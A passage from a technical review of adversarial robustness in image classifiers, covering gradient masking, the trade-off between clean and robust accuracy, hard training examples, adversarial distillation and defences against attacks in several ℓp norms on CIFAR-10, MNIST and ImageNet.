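The random starting directions are probably not the main source of the high score, since a version of OPL without them scored 76.81%. If something is masking the gradients, the repeated updates are a more likely cause, and Miyato and colleagues described the oscillators as noisy when N = 2. Masking is possible even though every operation in such a network has a usable derivative. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe gradient masking in fully differentiable models with no component like JPEG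 compression to explain it.

Habibi and colleagues offer another explanation for the collapse at N = 4. They conjecture that two-dimensional arrows are coupled too tightly for single features to follow the attack, and that extra dimensions let the attack get past the coupling. The measurements fit this conjecture, but they would look much the same if the gradients were misleading at N = 2 and useful at N = 4.

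The training is also less reliable than the main result suggests. Five runs gave a standard deviation of 0.76 points, but further experiments include two runs with identical settings that reached 75.85% and 30.13%.

A more revealing attack could copy the step that broke the multi-resolution ensemble. The tester would make adversarial examples on a close variant of OPL whose gradients clearly work, such as the version with N = 4 or one without the projection, and try them on the version with N = 2. These variants should be better sources than a ResNet-50, whose architecture is completely different.

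Without such a test, the reported accuracy justifies examining OPL but not yet abandoning adversarial training. The defences re-tested by Lee and Kim or by Zhang and colleagues kept between 0% and 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and most had started above 60%. If OPL lost half of its reported accuracy, it would still have about 38%, close to what Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient penalty achieved on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples.

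## What does robustness cost in accuracy on ordinary images?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports 95.29% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet and 85.49% for the same type of network after PGD training. The drop in accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports clean accuracies of 94.17%, 91.78% and 87.19% for networks trained using PGD with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

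Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. If it is, any substitute for PGD training that makes networks equally robust will lose accuracy too. If it comes from the training method or from a shortage of images, better training could remove it.

### A problem where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

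- One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals η·y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

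An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. For an example with y = +1, their average is then centred on −0.03 instead of 0.03, and the classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a maximum accuracy of 95%, with or without the attack.

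A classifier that combines the two kinds of features faces the same conflict. When the strong feature is +1 and the weak ones point to −1, the input could be a clean example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, or an attacked example of class +1 whose strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell them apart, so it must give both the same answer. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, and the attacker can disguise the other 95% to look like them. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 76%, and at 99% it is at most 19%.

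More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues proved, for slightly larger η, that a standard linear classifier trained for ordinary accuracy keeps less than 1% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% with or without the attack. They conclude that adversarial training is necessary in this setting, but this assumes that the classifier is trained on all the features. In an experiment on MNIST, they also obtained a robust linear classifier by ordinary training on only the features that correlate fairly well with the label.

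The theorem proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they conflict in photographs. People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks also use fragile features that people ignore. A network that stops using those features during robust training would lose some accuracy even if a perfect classifier existed.

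### How far apart the classes are

A conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable only if classes overlap or lie very close together. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which the inputs are points on a line and the label switches after every interval of length ε. The classifier that is perfect on clean inputs is wrong on all of them under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

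Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images are like this by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image of a different class. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Twice the budget (2ε) |
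|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, although Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. This also holds for the larger values of ε that are usual for MNIST (0.3) and ImageNet (4/255).

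They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. Suppose the classes of CIFAR-10 really are 0.212 apart, and an attacker moves an image by 0.031. The image is still within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so its label doesn't change. The two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem don't meet the separation condition, because noise makes them overlap.

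The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. The classifier relies on the distance to every image a class could contain, but only a sample of those images is available for training. The condition is also easy to meet in the ℓ∞ norm, because two images are at least 0.212 apart if even one of their 3,072 pixel values differs by that much. A classifier based on distances would need a new image to lie close to the training images of its own class, and the measurements don't show whether it does.

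The classes themselves may also be closer together than the sampled images are. After being attacked, some of the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues showed to people looked like a different class. A perfectly robust classifier would still have to give those images their original labels.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from training methods, and their experiments suggest that the main difficulty is generalisation. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of training images and 83.51% of test images. Under attack, it classified about 93% of training images correctly but only 43.51% of test images, so its robustness did not carry over to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise.

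Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped somewhat. On SVHN, it raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, it slightly lowered robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy to 85.20%, still well below the 93.87% from ordinary training.

### Correct extra data can increase the error

Too few training images can cause a trade-off between robustness and accuracy even when a perfect, robust solution exists and the network could represent it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with linear functions of three inputs.

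Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, w), and training always picks the smallest weights that fit the data. If the only training example is (0, 0, 1), training finds (0, 0, w). Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels, and the equivalent here is adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct output of 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, w).

Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, and the average square is 1 for the first input and 10 for the second. The mean squared errors are

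before: 1 · (1 − 0)² + 10 · 0² = 1

after: 1 · (1 − 0.5)² + 10 · 0.5² = 2.75

Adding the extra example almost tripled the error, even though the example was correct. It made the first weight more accurate but the second less accurate, and the second weight affects the error more because its input varies more. With enough examples to determine all three weights, the error would be zero.

Raghunathan and colleagues found a matching pattern on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they used more labelled images. They suggest that the gap would vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had instead found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew. The effect of training set size therefore varies with the dataset and the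 attack.

Robust self-training can use unlabelled images to supply some of the missing data. An ordinarily trained network first labels the extra images, and a second network then trains adversarially on these and the original images. Of the weights that fit both examples in the linear example, this method chooses those whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary solution's. These weights are (10/11, 1/11, w), and their error is only 0.09.

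Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for linear regression without noise in the labels, this method never increases the clean error and makes the robust error equally low. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that the method also removes most of the trade-off when fitting a staircase-shaped curve. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training for every number of labelled images they tried. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, though, and the CIFAR-10 improvement doesn't show that the method matches the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

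### TRADES: choosing a point on the trade-off

Whatever causes the trade-off, a trainer has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to make that choice adjustable. They split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that a change within the budget can push across a decision boundary. One of their networks had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD. Its natural error was therefore 15.08% and its measured boundary error was 28.31%, which add up to a robust error of 43.39%.

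The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the budget: L(f(x), f(x′))

f(x) is the network's output for the clean image, and f(x′) is its output for an altered one. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises the largest change in output that an attack can cause. The second term doesn't use the label y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ.

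TRADES uses PGD to find x′. The search can't start exactly at x, because the model's outputs for x and x′ would be identical and the gradient would be zero, so TRADES first adds a little random noise to x.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
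| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first gains in robustness reduce clean accuracy only slightly for each point gained. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy by only one. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

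A table like this describes one network, one dataset and one training method. It can't show whether a different network or more training images would allow higher accuracy on both measures.

### How the cost has changed since 2017

On CIFAR-10, larger networks and synthetic images have raised both robustness and accuracy on ordinary images. The table compares leading robust networks with ordinarily trained ones. For CIFAR-10, the ordinary network is Zhang and colleagues' Wide ResNet. For ImageNet, it is the Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used to test their gradient penalty, and the robust network has the same architecture.

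| Robust network | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the ordinary network | Robust network under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | about 87% | 95.29% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 95.29% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 95.29% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 3-step PGD training, 2024 | 77.20% | 84.19% | 56.12% |

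The CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255 and the ImageNet budget 4/255.

On CIFAR-10, the newer robust networks are still four to six points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifiers, whose accuracy Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 100%. The gap disappears in the comparison above, but that comparison favours the robust networks, which were trained on many millions of synthetic images, while the ordinary network had only the original 50,000.

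This progress is evidence that any unavoidable conflict between clean and robust accuracy is smaller than the one seen in 2017. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, neither more data nor a larger network could have raised the two together beyond 95%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy has risen by almost nine points and robust accuracy by about 31. A smaller conflict may remain, particularly for images that an attack can make look like another class.

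On ImageNet, adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy by seven points. The gradient penalty lowers it by almost as much (6.4 points), so using it instead of PGD avoids little of the loss.

### Hard training images

Some training images seem to reduce robustness, so having more images doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. They removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest and trained a Wide ResNet on the rest with PGD. They measured robust accuracy with A³, an adaptive version of AutoAttack.

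| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The hardest images raise clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lower robust accuracy by 1.6 points, so they account for part of the trade-off.

Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can only memorise the hardest images. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, about the same as training on the 10,000 easiest. PGD training on the same hard images gave only 19.92% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy of 8.68% was worse than guessing. In another test, PGD-trained networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when these were in the training set and 0% when they were not. The researchers had picked images that networks tend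 to get wrong, which makes the 0% less surprising.

They explain the effect with a version of Tsipras and colleagues' problem. In this version, hard examples have no strong feature, only weak ones and a "memorisation feature" that is reliable in training but fragile on new examples. They prove that adding hard examples always lowers robust accuracy in this setting, though it can raise clean accuracy. Most of this follows from how they define a hard example, so the experiments are better evidence.

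Removing hard images also throws away useful information. Lee and colleagues instead soften their labels, giving more of the probability to other classes the harder the image is. This raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. Softening every label equally, by the same average amount, gave a robust accuracy of only 51.99%.

On SVHN, softening raised accuracy by 24 points under PGD but by only 7 under A³, so part of the PGD gain came from making that attack less effective. The harm from hard images depends on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, removing the hardest tenth of the CIFAR-10 images slightly lowered robust accuracy.

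### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found a similar group of images while studying adversarial distillation, in which a student network trains on attacked images to match the output probabilities of a robust teacher network instead of fixed labels. They were investigating why a more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student, and can even produce a less robust one.

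They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each, and stopped training each network at its peak robust accuracy. They call a training image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 of its networks misclassified it.

| Architecture | Robustly unlearnable images (of 50,000) |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
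| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1,697 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 1,559 |

Larger networks can learn most of the images that the smallest one can't, so wrong labels or damaged pictures can't be the main reason it fails on them. The ability to learn these images may be one reason larger networks have improved both clean and robust accuracy.

To explain the harm, Lee and Chung analysed a two-layer network that can represent the useful feature in most examples but not the one in a few unlearnable examples:

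1. The network learns the feature it can represent, and the loss on most examples becomes small.
2. The unlearnable examples still have a high loss, so they dominate the later weight updates.
3. The network lowers their loss by memorising the random noise in them.
4. An attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to a new example and override the useful feature.

They proved that this makes the network's robust error at least about 50%, no better than guessing between the two classes, even though the network has learned the useful feature. A teacher that is confident about the unlearnable examples has the same effect as fixed labels, but one that gives both classes equal probability on those examples prevents the memorisation for at least as long as it would otherwise take to develop.

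The proof relies on strong assumptions. It requires the number of input dimensions to be at least roughly the square of the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions and would need about 2.5 billion. The proof also assumes that training attacks alter only the useful feature, while test attacks can alter the whole input. Real PGD training alters the noise too, which might discourage some of the memorisation.

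The experiments on real images support the theory. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods on CIFAR-10. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by the entropy of its predictions. With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, when the teacher is completely confident, to 2.3, when it gives every class equal probability.

| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student's clean accuracy | Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | Drop from the student's peak robust accuracy |
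|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The uncertain teacher's students were ten points more robust on average, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Two teachers can differ in many other ways, but Lee and Chung found the same pattern across a wide range of published robust networks. The student's robustness correlated positively with the teacher's entropy on these images and negatively with the teacher's own robust accuracy.

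## Does robustness to one type of attack carry over to others?

PGD adversarial training protects a network mainly against the type of change used in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks also resists many ℓ2 attacks, but it usually fails when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels. Researchers have tested most substitutes for PGD training only under ℓ∞ attacks, and those results don't show how well the substitutes resist other types of change.

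### Three budgets on CIFAR-10

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 12. The table gives the three common budgets in grey levels, for an attacker who changes one value and for one who changes all values equally.

| Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest equal change to all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 127 | 2.3 |
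| ℓ1, 12 | 255 | 1.0 |

Each of these budgets allows some changes that the others forbid. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every value by 8 levels makes a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, over three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker can move a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ1 attacker can turn four black pixels white, which exceeds both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits.

A linear classifier shows why resisting one kind of change can leave a network open to another. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The strongest ℓ1 attack with budget ε changes only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the margin by ε times that absolute weight. Suppose classifier A puts a weight of 1 on a single pixel, and classifier B puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers A's margin by 0.1 and B's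 by 1, so ℓ∞ training favours A. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 1 lowers A's margin by 1 and B's by 0.1, so ℓ1 training favours B.

### Where ℓ∞ training stops protecting

The early evidence came from the PGD-trained MNIST network that Mądry's group released for a public attack contest, which allowed only ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and used EAD, an attack that favours changes to a few pixels. They made the examples on three undefended networks and tested them on the PGD-trained one. In one setting, EAD fooled it on 94.5% of images with an average ℓ1 change of 34, equivalent to turning 34 black pixels white. PGD fooled it on 99.9%, but only with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.8 and an average ℓ1 change of 271.

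EAD's changes were still large, with an average ℓ2 length of 4.2. When the changes were smaller, averaging 2.6, EAD fooled the network on 39.9% of images. Training with a larger ℓ∞ budget did not solve this, because at a budget of 0.4 the network's accuracy on unaltered images fell to 11.35%, the score it would get by answering "1" every time.

Schott and colleagues found that the ℓ2 changes needed to fool the same defence were as small as those needed to fool undefended networks. The same was true of ℓ0 changes, which are measured by the number of pixels altered. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) measured 11.3% accuracy for an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports attacks under which PGD-trained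 networks do worse than undefended ones.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure to the thresholds in the network's first layer. An ℓ∞ attacker can't push a black pixel past the threshold, but an ℓ2 attacker can. The gradient below the threshold is zero, so ℓ2 PGD fails, but gradient-free attacks succeed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that soft quantisation has a similar weakness.

On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training protects against ℓ2 attacks much better than against ℓ1 attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained a separate ResNet-18 for each norm, using the three budgets above. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three kinds of attack.

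| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

Larger networks and more data did not close the gap. A much larger ℓ∞-trained network that also used extra training images kept 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞-trained networks that Croce and Hein tested kept between 0% and 3.1% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 255.

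Recent tests also show that robustness under one norm does not reliably carry over to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks under several norms. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞, and ℓ1 attacks were the most damaging to ℓ∞-trained networks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks CIFAR-10 networks separately for each norm. The same seven networks rank highest under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, in a different order, but only one of them is in the top seven under ℓ∞ attacks.

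### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks in a problem where each example has one strong feature and many weak ones. Tsipras and colleagues had used the same problem to study clean accuracy. A small ℓ∞ attack can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but that budget is far too small to reverse thousands of weak ones.

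Now compare two attacked examples:

- The label is +1, and an ℓ∞ attacker has reversed the weak features. The strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak ones lean towards −1.
- The label is −1, and an ℓ1 attacker has flipped the strong feature. Again, the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak ones lean towards −1.

The inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so no classifier can tell the cases apart. A classifier that answers +1 on 80% of these inputs is right 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. Its average accuracy under the two attacks therefore can't exceed 50%, which it would also get by always giving the same answer.

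They proved a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature away from the position the classifier relies on. But they caution that such problems are much simpler than real images, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in photographs.

### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several attacks at once to measure the conflict on real images. They attacked each image in every norm, then trained either on the version with the highest loss (the "max" strategy) or on all the versions (the "avg" strategy).

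They first needed a better ℓ1 attack. Ordinary PGD would alter only one pixel value at a time, because the steepest ℓ1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient. Their version changes a chosen percentage of the pixel values at each step, picking those with the largest gradients.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only on ℓ1 attacks kept 66.2% under those. If the two defences did not conflict, a single network could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The "max" strategy reached 61.1% and "avg" 59.4%, so defending against both attacks lowered accuracy by at least five points. The "max" and "avg" networks both classified their training images perfectly, which suggests that they had memorised some of them instead of learning features that resist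 both attacks.

On MNIST, a network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together correctly classified only about 50% of images under all three attacks (its union accuracy). The network again learned thresholds, which stopped ℓ∞ attacks and hid the gradients that the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks needed. PGD training with several norms can therefore produce gradient masking, even if each attack works well on an ordinary network.

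An attacker can also mix types of change, for instance by using half of the rotation budget and half of the ℓ∞ budget on the same image. On CIFAR-10, such mixtures cut the accuracy of a network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, mixing these two norms gives the attacker no advantage.

### Combining the attacks at every step

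In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed a single attack that covers all three norms. The attack, multi steepest descent (MSD), computes the gradient once per step and tries three moves from the current image, one for each norm. It brings each result back within that norm's budget and keeps the one with the highest loss. The attack can therefore begin with small changes everywhere and later switch to large changes in a few places.

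On MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg". It was also easier to tune. About 40% of the MSD settings tested gave more than 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the "max" settings gave more than 40%. On CIFAR-10, the reported union accuracy was 47.0% for MSD and 40.6% for the better of the two older strategies.

The CIFAR-10 advantage over "max" disappeared when Croce and Hein trained all the methods themselves and used stronger attacks.

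| Training method (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One norm at random per batch | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| "Max" | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Training only on ℓ∞ attacks gave 48.1% accuracy under those attacks, so 44.0% under attacks in all three norms together is a modest loss. "Max" takes nearly three times as much computation as PGD training for one norm, and MSD takes about twice as much.

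### Two norms that cover a third

E-AT, Croce and Hein's own method, takes about as much computation as training for one norm. It uses only the two extremes, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and picks one of them for each batch. Its justification is exact for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier with weights w has a margin m that survives both attacks, so that

ε∞ · Σ|wᵢ| < m and ε₁ · max|wᵢ| < m

The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so

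Σwᵢ² < m² / (ε₁ε∞)

Suppose a linear classifier with weights wᵢ withstands every ℓ1 change up to ε₁ and every ℓ∞ change up to ε∞. An ℓ2 attack lowers its margin by at most the attack's length times √(Σwᵢ²). Robustness to the other two attacks limits how large √(Σwᵢ²) can be relative to the margin, so the classifier also withstands every ℓ2 change up to √(ε₁ε∞). For ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this is about 0.61, more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, but E-AT, which trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, has ℓ2 accuracy in the table close to that of the methods that train on ℓ2 attacks.

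By the same argument, E-AT should fail when the ℓ2 budget is far above 0.61. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, raised the budget to 1.5. E-AT's union accuracy fell to 25.5%, while "max", which trains on the strongest attack, reached 35.6%.

E-AT is most useful for adapting a network that is already robust in one norm. During fine-tuning, it more often uses the attack that currently causes more errors. Three passes through CIFAR-10 raised the large network's union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose by 50 points, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell by 11. On ImageNet, one pass raised a vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

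### RAMP and newer methods

Jiang and Singh found that fine-tuning on ℓ1 attacks quickly destroys ℓ∞ robustness. Their method, RAMP, attacks each image separately with ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations and trains on whichever version gives the higher loss. It adds a penalty that pulls the network's output for the ℓ1 version towards its output for the ℓ∞ version, but only for images that the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. When training from scratch, RAMP also mixes in the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction to the adversarial update.

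Networks trained from scratch with RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for "max", a difference about the size of the variation between runs. RAMP had a larger lead in fine-tuning large networks, with 53.3% on CIFAR-10, against 51.6% for E-AT, and 29.1% on ImageNet, against 23.4%. The ImageNet lead may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Croce and Hein had measured 26.7% for E-AT with the same type of transformer.

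*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to RAMP and claims the best union accuracy for two sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) routes each image among several specialised networks. It reports 18.23% union accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.84%. The gains are real if the figures hold under adaptive attacks, but defending against three norms is still much harder than defending against one.

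### Attacks that no norm describes

A real attacker does not have to stay within any of these norms. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet attacks that networks had not been trained on, and concluded that existing defences gave little protection against them. Croce and Hein ran similar tests on CIFAR-10, including fog and snow patterns optimised to cause errors, elastic warping, and changes to JPEG-compressed data. They also measured accuracy on ordinary, unoptimised corruptions such as blur.

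| Test (CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet) | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Striped (Gabor) noise | 35.0% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| Elastic warping | 0.2% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| JPEG changes | 0.0% | 5.1% | 38.7% |
| A few altered pixels | 0.1% | 7.3% | 39.5% |
| Altered patches | 8.1% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| Altered frames | 2.6% | 26.2% | 30.5% |
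| All eight attacks together | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Ordinary corruptions | 71.6% | 72.6% | 71.3% |

ℓ∞ training helped against every attack except fog, where it lowered accuracy by 11 points. Compared with ℓ∞ training, E-AT helped most against JPEG changes and the attack that alters a few pixels, with gains of more than 30 points each. Heavy changes to a few pixels resemble the ℓ1 attacks used in its training. Neither method made much difference on ordinary corruptions, although ℓ2 training raised accuracy there to 79.2%.

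A 2025 workshop study, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models under six kinds of black-box attack. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 networks on adversarial examples made them more robust to structural changes to images but not to changes in colour. Small ℓp changes leave an image's overall colours almost intact, so adversarial training gives a network little exposure to colour shifts.

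### Do methods that never see an attack generalise better?

Training without attacks has shown no general advantage in measured comparisons, although it could in principle avoid overfitting to one norm. Randomised smoothing, for example, gives a direct guarantee for ℓ2 changes but only a much weaker one for ℓ∞ changes. In Ford and colleagues' tests, networks trained with noise did better than PGD-trained ones on grainy images but worse on blurred ones.

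Jiang and Singh tested a network designed to handle ordinary corruptions rather than attacks. It scored 91.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 73.4% for an ℓ∞-trained network of the same type. It also did better against optimised fog, scoring 74.5% to the other network's 44.7%. But it scored 12.6% under elastic warping and 0% under JPEG changes, where the ℓ∞-trained network scored 56.6% and 33.4%.

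The strongest evidence for training without attacks comes from MNIST. Schott and colleagues' analysis by synthesis (ABS) classifier learns a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, ABS finds the closest match each model can generate and picks the class with the best one. A second version first rounds every pixel to black or white. Maini and colleagues compared the published results with their own.

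| MNIST classifier | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 or ℓ0 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training on ℓ∞ attacks | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% | 8% |
| ABS with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% | 39% |
| MSD | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

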